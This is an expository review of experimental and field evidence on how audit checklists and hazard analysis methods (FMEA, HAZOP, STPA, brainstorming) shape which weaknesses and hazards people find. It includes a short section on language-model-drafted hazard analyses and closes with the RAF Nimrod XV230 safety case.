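Most of the people in the experiments so far were students doing tasks that researchers had set. Auditors provide more direct evidence because they fill in forms as part of their job. They check companies' accounts, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 the auditors of larger American public companies have also had to judge internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or expose errors and fraud, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. Auditors write up this work on questionnaires, checklists or memos, so researchers can give them identical files on one company, vary the form, and compare the results. If the file comes from a real fraud, the researchers also know what was wrong.

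Auditors who filled in a questionnaire found more weaknesses than auditors who wrote a narrative, but auditors with a fraud checklist were less suspicious of a company that had committed fraud. Both results can be true because the researchers measured different things. A form can help people find the weaknesses its questions cover and still leave them too relaxed about the company as a whole. Neither result shows whether the form made auditors miss weaknesses it did not cover, and few experiments have looked at that.

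### Weaknesses outside the form

In an experiment on computerised decision aids, Seow (2011), *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, found that users of a more restrictive aid were less able to identify problems that it did not prompt them to consider. An aid is *restrictive* to the extent that its built-in rules force users to change how they reach a decision. For example, a program that shows one question at a time and won't move on without an answer is more restrictive than a printed list, which people can read in any order or put aside.

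This comes close to demonstrating narrowing directly, and it suggests that a form's effect depends on how tightly it controls its user as well as on what it lists. But the comparison is between a tighter aid and a looser one, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a blank page.

Letting people choose their own aid may not solve the problem. Mălăescu and Sutton (2015), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on cognitive load*, found that the users most easily dominated by an aid were also the most willing to adopt a restrictive one. The restrictive aid saved them effort, but they learned less from using it.

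The main contrary evidence comes from software inspection. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) ran the experiment with 48 graduate students before the study of professional developers described earlier. Teams of three looked for faults in specifications, the documents that set out what a program must do. Some teams had no particular method, and some had a general checklist. In the other teams, each reviewer had a "scenario", a set of questions aimed at one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions.

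Scenario reviewers found more of the faults their questions targeted and did about as well as everyone else on the rest, so the researchers found no sign that directing people's attention narrows it. The scenario teams' detection rate was roughly 35% higher overall. Reviewers with the general checklist did no better than those with no method.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop in detection of the other faults. The scenarios also seemed to suit one of the two test documents better than the other. Porter and Votta's professional developers also did better with scenarios, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no advantage when they repeated the student experiment in 1997.

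These results may differ from Seow's because a scenario guides reviewers without restricting them. The reviewers still had the whole specification and could write down any fault they noticed. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the aids also differed.

A form can also affect how people judge something that it does not cover. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, asked 55 experienced auditors at a large Dutch firm to assess accounting methods that made a company's profits look better without clearly breaking the rules. Half of them first completed a checklist of the disclosures that accounting standards require. The company had made all of these disclosures, but that has no bearing on whether its methods were appropriate. The auditors who had completed the checklist judged the methods more acceptable than the other auditors did.

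The researchers in that experiment asked everyone about the accounting methods, so nobody had to think of the problem unaided. A clean result on one subject seems to have reassured auditors about another. The effect was stronger when the company's management had hired the auditor than when an independent committee had. In practice, a form and an incentive to please the client may therefore reinforce each other, which makes it harder to tell from field records which of them caused an omission.

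### Weaknesses the form points to

Forms do better when researchers count the weaknesses auditors find. *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation* (Lloyd Bierstaker and Thibodeau, 2006) reports a field experiment with 73 auditors. Those who completed a questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses in the design of a company's controls than those who wrote a narrative. Lloyd Bierstaker and Thibodeau suggest that the questions prompted auditors to use knowledge of controls they already had. The master list similarly helped the MBA students recognise many objectives they had failed to think of.

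A standard questionnaire covers standard controls, so many of the extra weaknesses were probably ones it listed. A form can raise the total and still narrow what people look for, as in the invented example of 20 harms. Writing a narrative also takes time, so an auditor who has to describe how a company handles its invoices may spend less time looking for gaps.

Some structured methods supply no list. In the "5 Whys", an auditor asks why an error happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. A "fishbone" diagram arranges possible causes as branches off a central line. In *Root Cause Analysis and Its Effect on Auditors' Judgments and Decisions*, DeZoort, Doxey and Pollard studied 147 auditors dealing with an error in a client's accounts. They randomly assigned each auditor to one of these methods, an unstructured analysis of causes, or no analysis of causes. Auditors who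 used a structured method were more likely to trace the error to a failure of the company's controls, and they took the error more seriously.

The 5 Whys is encouraging because it requires auditors to think further without naming any particular cause. Its evidence about unlisted harms is only indirect, though, since the researchers examined whether auditors would reach one kind of cause. The method's effect on how seriously auditors took the error also depended on whether it suited their style of thinking, so a firm that required everyone to use one method might lose part of the benefit.

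A short instruction can sometimes broaden the questions professionals plan to ask about as much as a detailed checklist does. Liu (2012) asked 154 people with about a year's auditing experience on average to plan how they would question a client's staff about an accounting issue. Some had a simple instruction based on research into planning, others had a detailed checklist, and the rest had no aid. Those with the instruction planned more questions than those with no aid, and planned to put them to a larger and more varied group of staff. The checklist had similar overall effects, but it was more complex to use and led to less emphasis on checking the answers by other means. The participants did not go on to question anyone, so the study does not show whether the extra questions would have uncovered more problems.

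In security assessment, the aid is often a catalogue of known threats. De Gramatica and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment*, studied professionals in air traffic management. People without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and safeguards about as good as those identified by security experts without one. The non-experts complained that large, general catalogues were hard to navigate. Experts valued a catalogue mainly because it gave them a shared vocabulary and let them check that they had forgotten nothing.

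So a catalogue may make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. But the study compared different people using different aids, so it can't show what a catalogue does to an expert's own ideas. The quality of the threats also says little about how many lay outside the catalogue. (Studies of hazard analysis and of privacy threat modelling raise the same problem.)

### More evidence, less concern

A form did the clearest harm when auditors had to judge how serious a weakness was. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis based a case on a real company that had suffered a fraud. The file contained 126 pieces of evidence about the company's "control environment", which includes its managers' integrity, its board's oversight and how it assigns responsibility.

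Fifty-four auditors with about four years' experience judged whether this environment could prevent fraud, and wrote up their assessment in one of three formats. The *supporting* format required evidence for their conclusion. The *balanced* format required important evidence on both sides, and the *component* format also required both sides, but separately for each part of the control environment. The auditors then rated how likely each of ten risk factors was to be a problem, from 1 (highly likely) to 10 (highly unlikely). Two people who had worked on the actual audit had classed four of the factors as serious weaknesses and six as strengths, and three audit partners had confirmed this.

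A second group of 54 auditors, mostly managers with nearly nine years' experience, each reviewed one of the first group's write-ups and gave their own ratings.

| Average per auditor | Supporting | Balanced | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence recorded | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Of these, positive | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Remainder | 13.1 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
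| Distance from the partners' ratings | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.89 |
| Rating of the six strengths | 6.89 | 7.43 | 7.28 |
| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

The component group rated the weaknesses about 1.7 points more favourably than the other two groups did, and its ratings were further from the partners'. The three groups rated the strengths similarly, so the component format made auditors worse at telling weaknesses from strengths, rather than more favourable about everything.

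Yet the component group recorded the most evidence. Agoglia and colleagues attribute the result to the mix of positive and negative evidence. On average, 62.8% of what a component auditor recorded was positive, compared with 43.5% for the supporting format and 49.6% for the balanced one. Even a troubled company does most things properly, so an auditor who has to fill in both sides for every component records a lot of positive evidence.

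The third row of the table makes the result odder. If everything that was not positive was negative, the component auditors recorded about 18.5 bad signs each, and the others about 13. Yet the component auditors were less concerned. A researcher who judged the formats by counting bad signs would have concluded that the component format worked best.

The experiment shows that people can give a harm too little weight even when it is on the page with evidence beside it. It does not test whether a form stops people from imagining a harm, because the researchers showed everyone all four weaknesses.

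In *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance in Internal Control Evaluation*, Murthy and Wheeler (2017) found a similar split when they varied how practising auditors saw the questions in a controls questionnaire. Auditors who saw one question at a time evaluated the individual controls more accurately than those who saw all the questions together, but were less accurate about the system's overall strength and how much further testing it needed. Whether a design appears to help therefore depends on whether a study scores the individual answers or the conclusion.

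### Fraud checklists

Critics of checklists most often cite studies that mainly measured an overall judgement of risk. In *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud*, Pincus (1989) gave some auditors a list of warning signs and others no list. Auditors with the list rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it when the company had committed fraud, but the list made no clear difference when the company was honest.

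Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same in a study of 69 auditors, using a fraud case that the American securities regulator had pursued. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors who started from a standard programme of audit tests designed tests less suited to catching the fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved.

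The second result is closer to narrowing than the first, because auditors have to come up with ideas when they design tests. A ready-made programme may have led them to keep ordinary tests where the case called for unusual ones. The lower risk ratings are harder to interpret. Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so a checklist that made auditors less worried about every client would also have lowered the ratings. Pincus's study included an honest company, which makes that explanation less likely.

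Pincus suggested two possible causes. Auditors with the list may have considered fewer relevant signs, or they may have considered a more even mix of good and bad ones. Agoglia and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better, since their component auditors considered more signs of every kind.

In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood tested a related explanation. *Dilution* occurs when irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. A client's paid staff holidays, for example, have nothing to do with fraud. But an auditor who compares the client with a mental picture of a typical fraudster may notice that the holidays don't fit and feel slightly reassured. Wood argued that a list of red flags would encourage this matching.

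The experiment gave 140 auditors, who averaged a little over three years' experience, a case about a textbook publisher. Some saw only relevant facts, and others also saw irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts lowered the fraud ratings of auditors with the list more than those of auditors without it. The list still impaired judgement when the risk of fraud was high. Murthy and Wheeler's results count slightly against this explanation, because irrelevant questions in their questionnaire did not reduce accuracy. But an irrelevant question on a form may have less influence than an irrelevant fact about the client.

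The bad results may have more to do with how auditors used these lists than with checklists in general. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, point out that some of the criticism concerns generic lists whose answers each auditor combined by personal judgement. They argue that lists tailored to the client, with a formal rule for combining the answers, could do better. Van Rinsum and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. In it, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) found that a checklist did not help auditors estimate the probability of fraud, but a more advanced expert system did help them tell fraudulent cases from honest ones.

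Working in a group may help as well. Alon and Dwyer (2010), in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, found that groups who had a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on it less. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, having auditors link a client's red flags to what its managers were trying to achieve increased the number of items they identified.

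A better rule for combining answers could correct overly reassuring results, but it would not account for a harm that none of the answers mentioned.

### How much experience protects against the form

Reviewers corrected much of the component format's effect in Agoglia and colleagues' experiment. After review, the component group's average rating of the weaknesses fell from 5.61 to 4.60, and the remaining difference from the other groups could easily be due to chance. The correction came mostly from reviewers who said they had a lot of experience reviewing assessments of this kind. Their average was 3.79, in line with the other formats, while the less experienced half averaged 5.03. These two averages are rough because each half had only about nine people, but experience was also linked to correction in an analysis of the whole sample.

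The reviewers received the same company file as the people whose work they were checking, so they could go back to the evidence and disagree. Reviewers elsewhere may lack this advantage. A manager or regulator who sees only the finished form would have to spot the problem from the form alone, and the form might contain no trace of an unlisted harm.

Experience also seems to reduce dilution. According to Wood, Shelton (1999) found that irrelevant facts swayed "senior" auditors, who rank below managers, but not experienced managers or partners. Firms often ask seniors to fill in the fraud questionnaire first.

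Some auditors ignore a checklist when its use is optional. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding asked ten audit managers and ten audit seniors in Sydney to think aloud while they looked for the significant risks in an 89-document file on a wine producer. The researchers and their colleagues had identified seven risks in the file. Nine of the auditors also received an optional 20-item checklist. Four of the nine consulted it, but only three really used it, at the end, to check whether they had forgotten anything.

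Auditors who received the checklist found 3.2 of the seven risks on average, compared with 3.0 for those who didn't. Managers found more risks with it (4.8 compared with 3.2), and seniors found fewer (2.0 compared with 2.8). With only four to six people in each group, this pattern could be chance rather than a sign that the checklist helps more experienced auditors and hinders less experienced ones. Using the checklist also can't explain much of the managers' higher average, because only one manager used it, and the transcripts show no additional risk that it helped anyone find.

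The auditors might have used the list more if they had been accountable for the result. White and Harding cite Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), whose participants relied too heavily on a checklist even when they knew it was inaccurate. In *Auditors & Decision Aids*, an experiment with 118 practitioners, reliance on an aid's recommendations varied with the risk of litigation and the risk in the client's controls. Auditors who expect to defend a decision in court may value a completed checklist more than auditors who take part in a study for a $30 gift voucher.

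The recordings also suggest a limit to how much this sort of checklist could have helped. It listed areas to investigate, such as the company's industry, strategy and finances. The auditors hardly needed the reminder, since they opened documents in an average of 7.9 of the file's eight categories with or without the list. They still missed more than half of the risks, often after reading about the relevant part of the business.

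## Which hazards do structured hazard analysis methods find and miss?

The questions on auditors' forms are mostly about problems that someone has met before. Engineers also use methods that generate new questions from a description of the system. Each method divides the system into parts, flows or commands, and the choice of method affects which hazards a team will find.

### Four ways to examine a pump

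Suppose a pump moves a flammable solvent from a road tanker into a storage tank. A sensor measures the level in the tank, a controller stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, and an operator can override the controller.

An analyst using a hazard checklist answers questions taken from design codes and past accidents, such as whether the tank has a separate high-level alarm and whether the hose is earthed so that static electricity cannot ignite the vapour. The earthing question is valuable because a spark can occur while every part of the system works normally. But the checklist does not help the analyst find hazards peculiar to this site, such as a night shift that overrides the controller to finish sooner.

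Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes four steps. The analyst sets the scope, lists the ways each component can fail, works out the causes and effects of each failure, and scores it for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If the solvent tank's level sensor sticks at "half full", for example, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. An analyst might score that failure 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a priority number of 189. An analyst who works through every component is unlikely to overlook the sensor. But FMEA has no row for a driver who delivers the wrong solvent, because no component has failed.

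HAZOP starts from the flows. A team divides the plant into sections, called nodes, and states what each one is meant to do. It then combines a guideword, such as "more", with a physical quantity, such as pressure, to get a deviation. For each deviation the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards seem too weak. In the pump example, the team would use "no flow" to identify the hazard of a pump running against a closed valve, and "other than", applied to the liquid's composition, to identify the hazard of the wrong solvent.

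In *HAZOPS are not the only fruit*, Crowley and Bowker describe limits of HAZOP that they have met in the offshore oil and gas industry. HAZOP depends on the plant having a normal steady state to deviate from, and it does not always cover human error systematically. Teams also tend to consider causes one at a time and within one node, so they could miss a power cut that stops the controller and the high-level alarm at once.

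*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as a way to fill gaps left by FMEA and HAZOP. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the prompts for this search: a command might be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

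Starting the pump while a cleaner is inside the tank would be a mistimed command, even if the pump, sensor and controller all worked. The analyst then asks how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the operator may not have known about the cleaner. STPA also leads fairly directly to the night shift's overrides, if the analyst has drawn the operator as one of the controllers. It helps less with hazards that don't arise from a command, such as a rusting tank floor.

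### Hazards that need no failure

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a function-based method in which analysts listed what a new system should do, how each function could fail, and what each failure would lead to. EUROCONTROL thought its guidance did not adequately cover some kinds of hazard, so it hired NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, to write more guidance.

De Jong (2004), in *Guidelines for the identification of hazards*, calls these hazards "functionally unimaginable" and explains why analysts would miss them. Air traffic controllers may come to rely too heavily on an alerting system because it works well. Pilots can lose track of the situation even when nothing in the system has failed. A list of functions may also be incomplete, because people notice some functions only after they fail.

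The remedy is a brainstorm with at most six people, including an air traffic controller, a pilot, a moderator and a note-taker. The controller and pilot must not have helped to design the operation, since designers tend to be poor critics of their own work. After short presentations, the group spends four half-hour sessions, with breaks in between, naming hazards. The rules are to name as many as possible and not to criticise or analyse any of them.

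Before the brainstorm, the moderator collects known hazards and sorts them into categories. If the group neglects an area, the moderator mentions a category, because naming a specific hazard might restrict what people imagine. The MBA students' results with examples and headings fit this advice. After the brainstorm, the moderator checks whether any hazards called for a new category. If none did, de Jong suspects that the moderator's preparation restricted the brainstorm.

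The guidelines strongly recommend brainstorming before the functional analysis, because people who have just spent a session on functional failures will be fixated on them. A brainstorm held afterwards therefore needs different participants. This is a claim that a structured method narrows the hazards people think of. NLR had a lot of practical experience with such sessions, but de Jong's cited source for the claim is a meeting with Bernard Nijstad, a psychologist who had studied brainstorming, and not a test on hazard analysts.

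NLR had used its approach at a large airport that wanted aircraft to taxi across a runway in use. Two brainstorms and a search of hazard and incident databases produced about 100 hazards. A significant share came from the databases, but these were generally vaguer and less applicable than the rest. Of the nine examples de Jong gives, a functional analysis would undoubtedly have found two, including an alerting system that reacts too late. Three others would have been hard to find that way, including a pilot who gets lost among complicated taxiways and enters the runway by accident.

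The largest risks involved hazards like the lost pilot, and even a perfect alerting system would not have reduced them much. The airport's planners later dropped the alerting system, simplified the taxiways and reduced the number of crossings. In this case, the hazards that a functional method would probably have missed were also the worst ones. But this relies on de Jong's judgement of what such a method would miss, because he reports no functional analysis of the same crossing. And one of the three surprising hazards came from an incident database rather than from the brainstorms.

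### How much does one method find?

Brainstorming did badly at identifying hazards in a study at an Israeli hospital. *Unstructured brainstorming is not enough* (2019), part of Kobo-Greenhut's doctoral research, compared it with a "methodical hazard identification checklist" on 10 medical and 12 administrative processes. Checklist users apply the same four hazard categories to each step of a process. A validation team reviewed the hazards from both methods and marked the unreasonable ones.

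The estimated probability that a brainstorming team would identify a hazard was 44% for administrative processes (95% confidence interval 35% to 54%) and 31% for medical ones (22% to 41%). The estimate for the checklist was 99% for both types of process.

The 99% suggests that the brainstorming teams found almost nothing that the checklist missed, which is evidence against narrowing. It does not show that the checklist caught nearly everything that could go wrong, because the reference set seems to have come from the two methods' own findings. The study also introduced the checklist, so the people who designed it had an interest in the result. Despite its name, the checklist is closer to a set of guidewords than to a closed form, because it asks four general questions at every step.

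Two structured methods can also produce very different lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used SWIFT, a "what if" technique with guidewords, and another used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

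| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also identified by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly identified by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not identified by the other group | 33 | 42 |

(The 17 and 16 differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other group stated once.)

From this overlap, Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in the next. With partial matches counted as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all the risks, the total would be 72 / 0.37, or about 195. A correction for small samples lowers this to 190. On that estimate, each group found about a third of the risks, and both missed roughly 80.

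The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. If both groups tended to find the obvious risks, the true total would be higher than 190.

The groups contained different people as well as using different methods, so the methods may not be the main reason for the small overlap. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and others in which two groups used FMEA on the same process and identified few risks in common. A hospital that repeated the same method with different staff might therefore find nearly as many additional risks as one that switched methods.

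Abdulkhaleq and Wagner partly dealt with this problem by having each of three groups of seven students use fault trees, FMEA and STPA once. Each group applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote.

| Average per task | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
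| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Students using STPA took 23% longer than those using FMEA but found 36% more requirements, so the extra time probably does not explain the whole difference. But groups used each method only three times in total, and most of the students had little experience with safety analysis.

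The first row adds up to 100%, so either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If they left duplicates in, each figure is a method's share of the total output rather than its coverage, and the figures can't show how much the methods overlapped. The second row may favour STPA, because the researchers sorted requirements into types partly with a scheme by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA.

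### Guidewords or specific failures

Many safety engineers believe that guidewords widen a team's search and detailed checklists narrow it. Primatech's *PHA Practices to Avoid* warns that completing a detailed checklist during a hazard review can replace the creative thinking the review needs. It recommends short checklists written for the application. Primatech sells software and training for these reviews, and its note gives no data.

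The largest comparison, MacGregor's *Results Matter*, suggests the opposite. It compared three HAZOP reviews in the oil and gas industry with reviews of the same facilities using "process flow failure modes" (PFFM). MacGregor is a consultant who has promoted PFFM since 2004, so she had a clear interest in the result.

The HAZOP teams began with empty worksheets and a standard list of 15 deviations, because their facilitators did not want to lead them. Before a PFFM meeting, the facilitator follows the flow through the plant, imagines each component failing or an operator making a mistake, and fills the worksheet with specific causes. The team then discusses these and adds others. The comparison therefore comes fairly close to testing general prompts against a list of specific failures.

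| Causes listed | HAZOP | PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Coking unit at a refinery | 688 | 1,470 |
| Total | 822 | 1,682 |

These are counts of causes, and several causes may lead to the same hazard. For the coking unit, MacGregor also removed every cause that appeared in both reviews, which left 95 from HAZOP and 1,024 from PFFM. The 95 led to 27 recommendations and the 1,024 led to 111, so a cause that only the HAZOP team found was more than twice as likely to produce a recommendation (28% against 11%). PFFM still had a large advantage, with about four times as many recommendations as HAZOP, but this was smaller than its advantage in causes, which was about 11 to 1.

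The HAZOP teams tended to miss failures that affect many components at once, such as a loss of power or of the compressed air that operates valves. Two of the three did not consider fire. They also missed valves left in the wrong position. MacGregor blames some of these omissions on teams that skipped parts of the method. The coking unit's team had to work through 15 deviations at each of 22 nodes, or 330 combinations, and the review took 12 days. The PFFM review of the same equipment took about 10 days of meetings, plus preparation.

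The specific list had gaps too. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team identified five causes that were missing from the PFFM worksheet and that nobody could have found from the drawings. They concerned things like where equipment stood and how staff maintained it. At the gas well, the HAZOP team raised forest fires and hailstorms, which PFFM facilitators did not normally put on the worksheet. But MacGregor held a full PFFM meeting only for the coking unit, and a meeting with local staff at the other two sites might have filled these gaps.

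The consultant kept the HAZOP worksheets closed while she prepared the PFFM ones, which reduces the risk of copying. But the coking unit's PFFM review took place after its HAZOP review, and one operator attended both. A different consultant using the two methods in the opposite order might well have found a smaller gap between them.

The warfarin study gives mixed evidence on guidewords. The SWIFT group identified about 30 risks an hour, and the HFMEA group about 13, excluding lunch. But the HFMEA group also had to rate each risk and decide which needed further work. The SWIFT group fully identified none of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious, and partly identified five.

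New prompts can reveal hazards that an earlier review missed. Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, devised keywords for small changes that accumulate unnoticed, such as ageing equipment and lost skills. When they tried the keywords at a gas terminal that had recently updated its HAZOP, they still found problems, including some caused by recent changes meant to solve other problems. A second review using any method might have found some of these. The researchers had to keep adding keywords during their three trials because participants raised subjects that the list did not cover.

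None of these studies compared guidewords, a closed checklist and a blank page by giving similar people the same case, so the belief that guidewords widen the search remains largely untested. PFFM and the Israeli checklist produced the largest gains, and in both, people ask questions about every component or step. So how finely a method divides the system may matter more than whether its questions are open or closed.

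### Hazards outside the diagram

Dividing a system into finer parts does not help assessors find hazards in anything the system's description omits. Both warfarin groups used a diagram that covered only the tasks the service controlled. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example through poor communication with their family doctors. Both groups largely missed these risks. No one in either group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics took blood samples.

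The HFMEA group raised the general problem of patients not understanding their treatment. According to Potts and colleagues, the group "parked" the problem because it did not readily fit the structure, and it never reached the final results. A narrower version, about whether staff checked that a patient understood a new dose, did make the list. This is a rare direct observation of a structured method leading a group to leave out a harm it had already identified.

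Boundaries cause similar problems in industry. MacGregor found that the coking unit's HAZOP had left out whole pieces of equipment, which she attributes to crowded drawings. Reviewing the missed equipment took another 1.9 days and led to 29 recommendations. Crowley and Bowker describe a contractor on an offshore project whose HAZOP covered only the separate pieces of pipe in its own contract. The review produced no meaningful analysis, and the team had to meet again with wider boundaries. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, suggests examining each boundary twice, once from each side, so that reviewers don't miss a cause in one section that has its consequence in the next.

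STPA's results depend on its diagram in the same way. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an extended version of the method included more control actions, including decisions made during development, and so found hazards that the standard version missed. The extended analysis was more complex and took longer.

Analysts also tend to leave their own tools out of the diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

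### Drafts by language models

Language models can fill in these worksheets quickly, but most studies check whether the entries are correct, not which hazards are missing. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. Results were worse in a HAZOP study by Qi and colleagues, summarised in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), where only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models produced were valid. A model could score perfectly on either measure and still omit the worst hazard.

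Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, came closer to measuring omissions. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a collection of 3,000 that car safety engineers had analysed. Each case supplied a driving situation and a malfunction, and the model had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Given three worked examples, the models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to harm, and their hazard descriptions failed mainly by leaving out critical details of the situation.

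Every case supplied the same malfunction, in which the car drives forward or applies torque when it should not. The cases therefore did not test whether the models could identify a malfunction themselves, which is the hard part of finding an unlisted hazard. Newer models may also do better.

A draft analysis could narrow the range of hazards engineers find even if everything in it is correct. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. In his model these effects multiply, so if each one left an engineer with 70% of their usual ability to find further hazards, together they would leave 34% (0.7³). His estimate that checking takes 60% to 70% of the engineer's effort is assumed, not measured.

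He describes two arrangements that should avoid most of the problem. Engineers and the AI can work separately and then combine their lists, or the engineers can finish their own list first and ask the AI what is missing. De Jong gave much the same advice about brainstorming and functional analysis in 2004. The advice would be fairly easy to test. Half the engineers would get the draft at the start, and the other half would get it after an hour of their own work. Researchers would then count the hazards each group found that the draft omitted.

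## Did major accidents come from hazards missing from the paperwork?

Studies can show that hazard analysis methods produce different lists, but not which of the missing hazards would have hurt anyone. Accidents do show that, and official investigators often check afterwards what the assessors had written down. They found different problems in the three cases below. Assessors had recorded the hazard that caused the fire that destroyed an RAF Nimrod, but they had underrated it. At the Buncefield fuel depot, nobody had listed an explosion as violent as the one that occurred, but few experts would have expected it. In a large set of American chemical accidents, more than half involved substances that the regulators' rules didn't cover.

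### A fire hazard that was on the list

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, blames fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in three stages, around 1969, 1979 and 1989.

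The Nimrod had a safety case, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The defence company BAE Systems did the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

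According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems had numbered the hazard H73 but had not properly assessed it. The company left 40% of its hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

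George Baber, who led the ministry's team, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" at a meeting in August 2004, and should have graded it higher. The forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* reproduces a BBC report of his evidence. Three months after the meeting, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review calls this a missed "wake up call". The team still had time to reopen H73, because the safety case was not finished until March 2005.

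This hazard was already recorded, so finding it took no extra imagination. Anyone who read the entry could have seen that the work on it was unfinished. The case resembles the audit experiment in which some auditors recorded more warning signs than their colleagues but worried less.

However, H73 may have covered what lit the fire but not how the fuel got there. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during mid-air refuelling, and the review implies that the safety case had not identified the fire risk from the refuelling system. This is hard to settle because most of the wreckage disappeared and the coroner disagreed about where the fuel came from.

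### Did the paperwork replace thought?

Haddon-Cave thought that box-ticking contributed to the Nimrod accident, but he put complacency first. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". On this account, the box-ticking was mostly a symptom of complacency, but it also did harm because the finished document gave what Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls a false sense of security.

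Haddon-Cave also found that financial, organisational and operational pressures contributed significantly to the project team's failures. Chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in about five years, repeated restructuring, and growing demands from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A team with the same targets but no structured template might have done no better.

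He wanted to keep safety cases but have the ministry write them itself, rename them "Risk Cases" and make them more focused. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which include "succinct", "home-grown" and "document-lite". The reform seems to have only partly worked. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, still requires safety cases, but it found that too often they were just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it.

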